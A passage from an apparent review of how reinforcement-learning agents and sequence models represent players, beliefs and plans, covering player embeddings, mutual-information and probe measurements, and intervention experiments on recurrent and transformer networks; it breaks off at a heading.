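The "ladder" consists of three unseen variables. VaRLAE computes the prior for z_s from the state, for z_a from the action and z_s, and for z_r from the reward and z_a. This order follows cause and effect, since the situation influences the action and both influence whether a goal is scored. The decoder identifies the player from z_r alone, so it cannot bypass the unseen variables by using the context directly. Liu and colleagues designed the ladder this way to prevent posterior collapse. They also raise β gradually from 0 to 1 at the start of training.

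To form the posterior, the encoder starts with the player's identity and the reward, then adds the action and finally the state. At each level it estimates a mean m and a variance v. It then works back down from state to reward. For z_s it uses its estimate directly, and for z_a and z_r it combines the estimate with the prior's mean m₀ and variance v₀:

posterior mean = (m/v + m₀/v₀) ÷ (1/v + 1/v₀)

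Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the estimate for a player is 2. The posterior mean is 1.6 if the estimate has a variance of 0.25, but only 0.4 if the variance is 4.

Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards a shared average. It helps when some individuals have little data. A player with one goal from five shots has a scoring rate of 20%, but five shots are weak evidence. If the league average is 4% and we give it the weight of 100 shots, the estimate becomes (1 + 4) ÷ (5 + 100), or 4.8%. A player with 40 goals from 300 shots has a rate of 13.3%, which shrinks only to 11%.

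In this scoring example, the amount of shrinkage depends on the number of shots, but VaRLAE's formula contains no such count. The encoder learns what variance to output for each player and situation, so any extra shrinkage for rarely seen players has to come from training. Liu and colleagues argue that the divergence penalty also stops the model from fitting too closely to the players it sees most often.

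### Which player has the puck?

Liu and colleagues first tested how often VaRLAE could identify the player with the puck in games held out from training. A fair test has to draw z from the prior, as their equations for generating a player do, because the posterior takes the player's identity as an input. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications. In the third column, the candidates are limited to players who had the puck in the last ten steps, plus the correct answer. The last column covers 51 players with fewer than 100 events each.

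| Model | All players | Recent players only | Rarely seen players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder without history | 9.4 | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Policy encoder of Grover and colleagues | 19.7 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| Recurrent network without embeddings | 36.5 | 54.2 | 6.7 |
| Recurrent, with deterministic embedding | 43.6 | 67.4 | 11.7 |
| Recurrent, with one variational layer | 46.6 | 71.8 | 24.3 |
| VaRLAE | 50.0 | 78.5 | 36.7 |

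For rarely seen players, replacing the deterministic embedding with a variational one raised identification accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and the ladder added another 12.4. Shrinkage should help most with these players, so the pattern supports the design. However, much of the overall accuracy comes from the game history, which includes who had the puck earlier and so narrows the candidates to players who are on the ice. The model therefore identifies players only partly by their style.

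The test also does not measure how much the posterior adds. If the posterior collapsed to the prior, z would still contain information about the situation, and the decoder could still use it to identify likely players. Plots of the posterior embeddings give some evidence of what they contain. Players who play the same position had similar embeddings, even though the model never received their positions. Events in the same zone of the rink also had similar embeddings.

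### Predicting goals and final scores

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the embeddings help another network predict if a shot will score. This network received the state, the shot and the embedding from the posterior. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen successful shot above a randomly chosen failed one. It was 0.86 without information about the player and 0.96 with VaRLAE's embedding. Precision, the share of predicted goals that were real, rose from 0.12 to 0.37, and recall, the share of real goals that the network predicted, rose from 0.79 to 0.98.

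These gains may be partly an artefact. The posterior takes the reward as an input, and the paper defines the reward as whether a goal is scored after the action. For a shot, this is also what the network has to predict, so by these definitions the embedding is computed from the outcome it is used to predict. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether the data list a shot and the resulting goal as one event or two.

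The results do not show whether the embedding supplies a better summary of the situation, the outcome of the shot, or both. If it clearly revealed the outcome, the network's precision should be well above 0.37. The policy encoder of Grover and colleagues, which in its original form receives no rewards, also reached an AUC of 0.97. But giving the network only the players' identities lowered the AUC to 0.70, so something other than identity must explain the improvement. Repeating the test with an encoder that does not receive the reward would separate these explanations. It would also be closer to real use, since nobody knows the outcome of a shot in advance.

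In the last test, Liu and colleagues predicted the final score difference at every point in a game. They used a DRQN to estimate how many more goals each team would score, then added the difference between the two estimates to the current score difference.

| Information about the player | Average error in goals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Identity only | 1.56 | 0.32 |
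| Policy encoder of Grover and colleagues | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| Recurrent, with deterministic embedding | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Recurrent, with one variational layer | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| VaRLAE | 1.28 | 0.29 |

The errors varied widely. If the standard deviations describe variation across the roughly 120 games in a test set, each average has a standard error of about 0.03. Chance is then unlikely to explain the improvement from 1.55 to 1.28, but it could explain VaRLAE's lead of 0.03 over the deterministic embedding. The overlap with the reward matters less here, because very few events lead to a goal. As in the shot test, part of the improvement may come from what the embedding records about the situation.

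### Separating a player from the situations

VaRLAE's embedding is meant to describe where a player acts, among other things. But location is a distraction if the aim is to represent the player's policy, because an encoder might recognise a defender from time spent near the home goal without learning anything about what that player does there. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, call such clues shortcuts. They distinguish three things that an embedding might capture: which states a player visits, which actions the player takes overall, and the player's policy, which is the action the player takes in each state.

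Much recent work does not test for this difference. Kang and Narasimhan observe that research on modelling partners and opponents usually measures how well an agent acts or predicts, and seldom checks whether the embedding identifies a policy. They place a 2025 method by Li, Shi and colleagues for coordinating with unfamiliar partners in the same family as LIAM. Methods in this family use an encoder to read a history and a decoder to predict behaviour.

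Behavioral INR uses one shared network that maps states to actions, and a vector for each episode that rescales and shifts the network's internal signals. It has no encoder, so it embeds a new episode by freezing the network and adjusting the vector for 40 steps to match the player's actions as closely as it can. The vector therefore has to capture how actions vary with the state. Training doesn't require labels for which player produced each episode.

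Kang and Narasimhan then trained probes to identify the player from the vector. With Formula One data, Behavioral INR identified the driver in unfamiliar racing conditions 19% of the time, compared with 15% for the best alternative. With online chess games, Behavioral INR reached 50%, while an encoder that read the history reached 70%. Kang and Narasimhan suggest that repeated openings and other regularities make it easier to recognise chess players without modelling how they choose moves.

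The clearest difference came from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the "players" were policies saved at different stages of training. In the original data, these policies visited different states, and every method identified them perfectly. In a much larger set with harder tests, Behavioral INR still identified every policy, while the best alternative's accuracy fell to 76%. That alternative was better at predicting the robot's actions, with a median squared error of 0.31 compared with 0.40. The gap in prediction is uncertain because each method had only two training runs, but an embedding can support accurate predictions without always identifying the policy.

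## Do trained recurrent agents encode the Bayesian belief?

A recurrent Q-network learns from observations and rewards, without being given the correct belief. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether such networks learn to track the belief anyway. They trained deep recurrent Q-networks in environments whose rules they knew, computed the belief after each history from those rules, and measured how much information the hidden state carried about it. This information increased during training, and networks with more of it generally earned more reward. However, very different kinds of memory can carry the same amount of information about a belief.

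### Mutual information and its estimation

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden state h and a belief b, it is:

I(h; b) = E[log₂(p(h, b) ÷ (p(h) p(b)))]

E is the average over pairs of h and b that occur together. If h and b are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero.

After two growls in the tiger problem, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97, 0.50 or 0.03, with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.26 and 0.37. The entropy, or uncertainty about which of these values the belief will take, is 1.56 bits, and this is the most information a hidden state can carry about the belief. A hidden state that holds the difference between the number of left and right growls carries all 1.56 bits, while one that holds only the latest growl carries about 0.75.

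For a trained network, nobody knows the probabilities in the formula. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore used a neural estimator that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018. A separate network, T, gives a score to each pair of a hidden state and a belief. Some pairs are matched, meaning that both come from the same history, and others are shuffled. Training adjusts T to maximize:

(average of T over matched pairs) − log(average of exp(T) over shuffled pairs)

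When the averages are exact, this quantity never exceeds the mutual information, and the best possible T makes them equal. Suppose a hidden state records a single growl, so it carries exactly 1 bit about the belief. Matched pairs always agree, and shuffled pairs agree half the time. If T scores every pair 0, the bound is 0. If T scores agreeing pairs 2 and the rest 0, the bound is 2 − ln(0.5e² + 0.5) = 0.57 in natural units, or 0.82 bits. Larger differences in score bring the bound closer to 1 bit.

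A low estimate may therefore mean only that T learned badly. Overfitting can make the estimate too high, because the published formula evaluates T on the same samples used to train it. In one environment, Lambrechts and colleagues could compare their estimates with a known maximum.

### Recurrent Q-networks in the T-Maze

That environment is the T-Maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, and its first observation shows whether the treasure will be up or down at the junction at the other end. The corridor squares all look the same. The agent earns a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall.

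Lambrechts and colleagues compared five kinds of recurrent layer: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU), and two bistable cells designed for long-lasting memory, the BRC and nBRC. They trained each kind four times and gave the networks past actions as well as observations.

A 50-step corridor has 51 squares, including the start and the junction. The treasure can be in either of two places, so the agent can be in 2 × 51 = 102 states before the episode ends. Moves always succeed, so the correct belief gives the true state a probability of 1. An agent on the best route spends one step on each square, and the two layouts are equally common, so all 102 beliefs are equally likely. Their entropy is log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits, which is the most information any hidden state could carry about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. With a 100-step corridor, the maximum is log₂ 202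 = 7.66 bits, and the best networks reached about 7.0.

In the 50-step maze, the correlation between information and return was 0.82. The bistable cells did best on both measures and the LSTM did worst. No network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

Lambrechts and colleagues also tested a stochastic T-Maze, in which 30% of moves go in a random direction, and two versions of Mountain Hike. The hiker receives only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in the "varying" version it doesn't know which way it is facing at the start. Because the hiker's position is continuous, they approximated the belief with a particle filter and fed the particles to the estimator. The table shows the correlations between information and return.

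| Environment | Linear correlation, all cells | Rank correlation, all cells | Linear correlation for each kind of cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.67 |

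All the correlations are positive, but they combine measurements from different points in training. Information and return both tend to rise as a network trains, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information about the belief, but the threshold of 5 bits describes the networks they trained, and acting optimally in the maze requires much less. An agent can see whether it is in the corridor or at the junction, so it only has to remember the layout. A hidden state that held just the layout and the latest observation would carry 1.28 bits about the belief, which would be enough to act optimally.

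To estimate Q-values accurately, a network must also know how far the agent has come. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth 4 at the junction but only 4 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 1.46 at the start, so the value of moving right depends on the agent's position. A network trained by Q-learning therefore benefits from tracking that position even where the choice of action does not depend on it.

### Information about irrelevant variables

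To test whether networks keep the whole belief or only the useful part, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that had no effect on rewards. Each drifted at random, and the agent received noisy observations of it. During training, information about the relevant variables generally rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell. In the T-Maze, both continued to change long after the GRU had found the best policy.

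With four irrelevant variables, the GRU still carried more information about them than about the agent's place in the maze, because four random walks contain far more information. The change in information during training is therefore better evidence than the total of what the network learns to keep. The BRC was an exception in the T-Maze. Its information about irrelevant variables did not fall, and with four of them it neither gained information about the relevant variables nor reached a high return.

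### Histories from other policies

Lambrechts and colleagues measured information on histories produced by each network's own policy, which affects the result. On the best route through the T-Maze, the agent moves one square to the right at every step, so its position equals the number of steps taken. A network could therefore reach the 6.67-bit ceiling by counting steps and remembering the first observation, without using its actions to work out where it was, but its count would no longer match its position once the agent stepped backwards.

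They therefore repeated the measurement with policies that replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the agent's choices with random ones. The information still rose during training in every case, which is evidence against the networks only counting steps. They suggest this happened because the networks had trained on varied histories through exploration, and because Q-values generally require a richer summary of the history than the best policy does.

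More random actions lowered the information. Part of that drop may come from the histories, since acting more randomly changes how often the agent visits each square, which changes the maximum possible information. Lambrechts and colleagues ran this check only on the GRU, so it is unclear whether the other cells would give the same result.

### The re-encoding problem

Mutual information does not depend on how a network stores a belief. Any reversible re-encoding preserves it, so the probability, the log-odds and a scrambled code all score the same. A complete record of the history also gets the maximum score, because the belief can be calculated from it.

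Suppose that after five growls, one network stores the difference between the left and right counts, and another stores the growls as a list of +1s and −1s. Both networks contain the full 2.48 bits of information about the belief, but only the first has combined the evidence.

A linear probe, which predicts the belief from a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, is generally a stricter test. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in the belief that it explains. In this example, however, the probe gets an R² of 0.91 from both networks because it can add up the list itself. The score is below 1 because the probability is an S-shaped function of the difference. A probe for the log-odds would score 1 on both networks. The linear memories that Zhao and colleagues constructed hold logits in this linearly readable form.

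*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar complication in language models that inferred the mean and spread of a distribution from examples. The models represented these inferences on smooth but curved surfaces, so a linear probe can only approximate the encoded beliefs.

### Simulating a Bayesian agent

Testing in both directions reveals the surplus memory in the list of growls. The difference is easy to calculate from the list, but the list cannot be recovered from the difference, because several lists give the same difference. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to trained networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

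Meta-training gives an agent many tasks drawn from a distribution so that it learns to adapt to new ones. An agent is Bayes-optimal for that distribution if it earns the highest possible expected reward with the distribution as its prior. Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTM networks on ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and four bandit tasks, in which the agent chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the exact Bayesian solution was known.

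They gave the network and the Bayesian agent the same inputs and trained another network to map the states of one to the states of the other. They then measured the error in the mapped states and checked whether these produced the same predictions or rewards as the original states. If the mapping works in both directions, the network and the Bayesian agent are computationally equivalent.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayesian agents. Mapping the network's states to the Bayesian agent's states also worked well, but the reverse mapping did not always reproduce the right outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks retain more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same evidence about a coin's bias, so they lead to the same state in the Bayesian agent. They may lead to different states in the network because nothing in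 the training encourages it to merge them.

In bandit tasks, the states of even untrained networks could be mapped closely to the Bayesian agent's. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network keeps a record of its inputs and a flexible enough mapping can calculate the belief from that record. The frozen networks that Wang, He and Jin tested keep a similar record. A probe's score on a trained network is therefore hard to interpret without the score on an untrained one.

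Whether a trained agent is Bayes-optimal also depends on what it is rewarded for during training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training procedure to produce agents that respond to risk or behave differently in situations they know little about. Such an agent could track the correct belief and still choose different actions from an agent that maximizes expected reward.

### Belief-like states in value networks

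*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that estimate future reward but do not choose actions. The tasks come from experiments in which mice smell an odour and receive a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always arrives in one version and is missing 10% of the time in the other, so a long wait there becomes evidence that no reward is coming. The belief covers 25 states, each defined by whether the animal is waiting for an odour or a reward and how long it has been waiting.

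For each version, the researchers trained 12 GRU networks, each with 50 units, to estimate a single number. Training made their hidden states more similar to the belief, which consists of 25 numbers. The average R² of a linear probe for the belief rose from 0.38 to 0.61 when the reward always arrived and from 0.41 to 0.67 when it was sometimes missing.

The similarity was not necessary for the task. Networks with only two units learned accurate values, but their hidden states gave a much poorer reconstruction of the belief. The value in these tasks is a weighted sum of the belief's probabilities:

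V = Σₖ V(k) b(k)

Many different beliefs can give the same value, so a small network can track the value without distinguishing between them. According to *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), a recurrent policy's hidden state is usually interpreted as an approximate belief. Its title proposes an alternative based on gradients of value, which measure how future reward would change if the state changed slightly.

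Hennig and colleagues also tested larger random networks, training only the final layer. With suitable starting weights, these networks estimated value almost as well as fully trained ones, and linear probes could recover beliefs from them. In separate tests, probes recovered more from untrained networks with more units.

Trained and random networks did differ in how their hidden states changed over time. In the task where rewards are sometimes missing, the correct belief returns to "waiting for an odour" 15 steps after an unrewarded odour. The hidden states of the trained networks returned to their resting point in about the same time, while those of the best random networks took around 200 steps. The belief also takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. The same was true of the hidden states in every trained 50-unit network, but those of the random networks took about equally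 long after both.

These results are stronger evidence of a learned belief than decoding alone, but they come from tasks in which the network's behaviour cannot affect what happens next. Hennig and colleagues suggest that an agent that chooses its actions may learn poor beliefs about parts of the environment it rarely visits.

### Prediction and reward compared

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, extended the two-way test to agents that gather information and act on it. They compared two agents of the same size, each with a recurrent layer feeding a narrow "bottleneck" layer whose output goes to the policy. One agent learned everything from reward. In the other, reward trained only the policy, while the recurrent layer and bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward by maximizing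 the evidence lower bound.

The tasks included the tiger problem, with a version in which the tiger can change doors. On most tasks, both agents came close to the best possible return. Their recurrent layers were still far from equivalent to the belief, because their states could not be accurately recovered from it. The predictive agent's bottleneck matched the belief most closely. The reward-trained agent's bottleneck was the same size but matched less closely, so compression alone does not explain the predictive agent's closer match.

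The reward-trained agent did worse than the predictive agent on two harder tasks: the version of the tiger problem with a moving tiger and less reliable growls, and an "oracle" bandit with eleven arms. In the bandit, one of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the size of its reward identifies the best arm. Both agents tried the eleventh arm first, but only the predictive agent learned to use the information consistently.

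Kuo and colleagues then trained agents on a moving tiger with growls that were 70% accurate and tested them with growls that were 80% accurate. The predictive agent averaged −15.9 and the reward-trained agent −25.6. They attribute the difference to better representations, but the agents also learned from different signals, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the belief from other effects of learning to predict. Training the encoder on reward as well did not bring the bottleneck closer to the belief.

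These findings are compatible with those of Lambrechts and colleagues, because surplus memory does not lower mutual information.

### Belief geometry in transformers

Transformers trained to predict sequences provide some of the clearest evidence of beliefs encoded in a simple form. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses sequences generated from hidden Markov models, which resemble POMDPs without actions or rewards. In these models, an unseen state changes at random and produces a symbol at each step. The residual stream is the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each position in the sequence.

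One of their examples repeats a pattern of 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the pattern and reads "01" knows that the next digit is random. After "10", the 0 might be the random digit or the start of the pattern, so the next digit could be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit is 0 with probability one half, but the two beliefs lead to different predictions about later digits, so a network that tracks the belief has to represent them differently.

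For a process called Mess3, the belief consists of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and still found the pattern in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, which makes it unlikely that the map was calculating beliefs from a record of the inputs.

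In a second process, every third digit depends on two earlier random ones, and many of the 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, while differences in next-digit predictions explained 31%. The belief was spread over several layers, and a probe on the last layer alone missed it. When a probe fails to find a belief, the belief may therefore still be encoded in layers the probe didn't cover.

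Later work has tested how general this is. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) compared the similarities between pairs of beliefs with those between a network's representations of them, and found an R² between 0.99 and 1.00. It attributes the geometry to the training data rather than the type of network. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports, however, that attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, alters the ideal belief update.

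Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting agents, each with its own unseen memory. A joint belief assigns a probability to every combination of the agents' states. If one agent has 3 possible states and the other has 6, a joint belief takes 17 independent numbers, while two separate beliefs take only 2 + 5 = 7. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that the separate beliefs contain the same information as the joint belief if the two agents' states are independent at the start and the observer sees every signal they exchange. If the observer receives only a coarser record of the signals, the separate beliefs can lose information. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the transformers with an R² of at least 0.992, and replacing one belief inside the network usually changed the network's predictions as expected.

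All these transformers learned to predict the next symbol, which favors forming a complete belief more strongly than learning from reward does.

### Language models

Large language models also form beliefs about processes they first encounter in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, depending on the model and the process. The models were only continuing a sequence, so the result does not show that they track beliefs the same way when they act as agents.

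Poker is closer to a decision problem. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-style model on records of poker hands. They then used probes on its activations to decode the rank of a hand and its equity, which is the share of the pot a player wins on average. The decoded values correlated with theoretical beliefs. But most of the probes were nonlinear, and a nonlinear probe might calculate some of the equity itself from cards that the model had only stored.

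*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) probes an agent that acts. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open model that reasons in text before it answers, and its task is to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. The prompt shows the whole grid, so the probes test whether the model represents a state given in the prompt rather than a belief about a hidden one.

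| Quantity decoded | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

These figures are for combinations of position, key and door that were not in the probes' training data. The grid stayed in the prompt, so the model could still look up its position after reasoning. The lower scores mean that the probes recovered less from the last few tokens before the action, where Okcu and colleagues measured.

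## Does the agent act on what can be decoded from it?

Testing whether an agent acts on the information in its hidden state requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the hidden state and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. A probe cannot show whether the agent uses the information, because the experimenter trains the probe separately and the network never receives its output. Mutual information cannot show this either.

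### Control tasks for probes

Even as a test of what a hidden state contains, a probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because a flexible probe can do some of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. Their remedy is a control task, in which the experimenter replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. The random labels have nothing to do with what the network learned, so any success must come from the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

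selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a network stores a list of which side, left or right, each of five growls came from, and a probe has to report which side produced more. There are 32 possible lists, and the control task gives each a fixed random label, "left" or "right". A large neural-network probe can memorise all 32 labels, so it scores 100% on both tasks and its selectivity is zero. A linear probe also scores 100% on the real task, because it only has to add up the list, but it can perfectly fit only about one in 45,000 of the possible random labellings. In tests on parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy.

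*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task for being a different sort of problem from the real task. The control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, so the best strategy is to memorise words.

High selectivity also doesn't show that the network combined the evidence, since in the example the linear probe did the adding. Two useful baselines are a network with random recurrent weights, like those that Wang, He and Jin tested, and a probe that reads the raw observations instead of the hidden state. But all these baselines concern only what the hidden state contains, and a probe could beat them all by decoding information that the agent ignores.

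### Changing the tiger agent's memory

An agent that follows the optimal rule for the tiger problem listens until one side leads by two growls, then opens the opposite door. When it has heard only one growl, on the left, the log-odds that the tiger is on the left are 1.73. A linear probe decodes this value from the hidden state h as a weighted sum, w · h.

One possible intervention removes the information by setting the probe's reading to zero:

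h′ = h − (w · h) w ÷ ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The edit changes h only along the direction w. If the experimenter repeats the edit after every growl, an agent that relies on the log-odds never builds up a lead of two, so it listens forever. However, an agent might also stop opening doors because the edit damaged something else.

A more informative intervention overwrites the reading with a chosen value, t:

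h′ = h + (t − w · h) w ÷ ‖w‖²

Setting t to −1.73 changes the memory from "one more left" to "one more right". The agent should listen next in either case, so an experimenter who checked only the next action would see no effect. The agent's actions should differ after another growl.

| Next growl | Action with original memory | Action with changed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Open the right-hand door | Listen again |
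| Right | Listen again | Open the left-hand door |

Random damage is unlikely to produce this pattern. The pattern also suggests that the edited numbers represent the growls and not just a planned action, because the agent combines the false memory with new evidence. In a Q-network, the effect should be visible even sooner. If the problem ends when a door opens, the edit should immediately lower the estimated value of opening the right-hand door from −6.5 to −83.5.

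An edit to the hidden state that fails to change the agent's action is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. The network may store the same information twice and act on a copy that the probe didn't detect, or the edit may produce a hidden state unlike any that occurred in training. A successful edit still needs a control, so researchers often repeat the test with a random vector of the same length to check that the effect depends on the direction of the edit.

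### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to navigate simulated houses without sight. Each agent has an LSTM and receives only its goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it has to infer where the walls are from moves that fail. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency, which compares their routes with the shortest ones and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%.

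A linear probe on an agent's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. Another decoder used the memory to draw a floor plan of the area near the agent's path. The overlap between the decoded and true plans averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the decoder used the memory of an untrained network. Some of the detail came from what the decoder had learned about typical house layouts. For example, when the agent followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it.

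Wijmans and colleagues then had one agent travel from a starting point to a goal, copied its final memory into a second agent, and gave the second agent the same journey. The second agent cut out the first one's detours, and its path efficiency was 85.0%. It did equally well on the journey back, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat.

Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one that an untrained network had formed on the same route, scored about 72%, 13 points lower than those given the first agent's memory. Because 72% is already above the first agent's 62.9%, the 13-point difference is the better estimate of how much the transplanted memory helped.

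The transplant resembles an overwriting test, but the second agent had trained with memories of this kind. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to act on the information, but not whether the first agent did. More direct evidence comes from an experiment that limited the first agent's memory to its most recent steps. With only one step, it almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. This shows that the agent used old information, though not necessarily as a map.

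The agents also remembered detours less well than the rest of their route. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of maps in agents that had a depth camera, and suggest that sight allows simpler strategies. They did not compare the decoded maps with an exact belief about the layout of the house.

### Changing the plans of Sokoban players

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is visible, so studies of Sokoban agents give evidence about plans, not beliefs. But in recurrent agents that learned from reward alone, these studies test separately whether a plan can be decoded and whether the agent acts on it. The agents have three recurrent layers arranged like the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and update them three times before each move.

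Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better with the hidden state than with the raw board, so they were not computing the plan themselves.

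To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the probe's direction for the move into that route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the routes were paths for the agent itself and 200 in which they were paths for a box.

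| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe direction | Agent's path, random direction | Box's path, probe direction | Box's path, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between directions, so it matters that the experiment compared against them. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route, which suggests that the edit altered the planning process and not just the next move.

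Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar agent. They tried to redirect individual moves on ordinary difficult levels, using an edit much like the overwriting formula above. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if it could produce any alternative direction that did not obviously trap a box.

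| Quantity decoded | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Decoding accuracy was a poor predictor of whether edits based on a probe would change the agent's behavior. The probes for the next box and the agent's direction scored fairly high, but edits based on them rarely worked. Bush and colleagues report success rates of over 90%, which seem to conflict with the low rate for the agent's direction, but they chose levels where both routes led to a solution and edited many squares over many steps. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square, which left the rest of the plan in conflict with it. When they stopped editing, the agent usually returned to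 a better plan.

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the hidden state one channel at a time. A channel holds one number for every square of the board, and many channels had a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will move right". Editing the channels for box movements redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements redirected it in 53.2%, because those channels affect its choice only when it is not pushing a box. Editing the channels that held just the next action worked in nearly 100% of cases, but these channels are so close to the network's output that the result reveals little about planning.

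In the follow-up study, the researchers also erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that held paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

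Taufeeque and colleagues could also trace how the network builds a plan because they could interpret its channels. Its weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, allowing another to form. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. This analysis goes well beyond decoding because it explains how the network computes the plan that it then uses.

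### Changing beliefs

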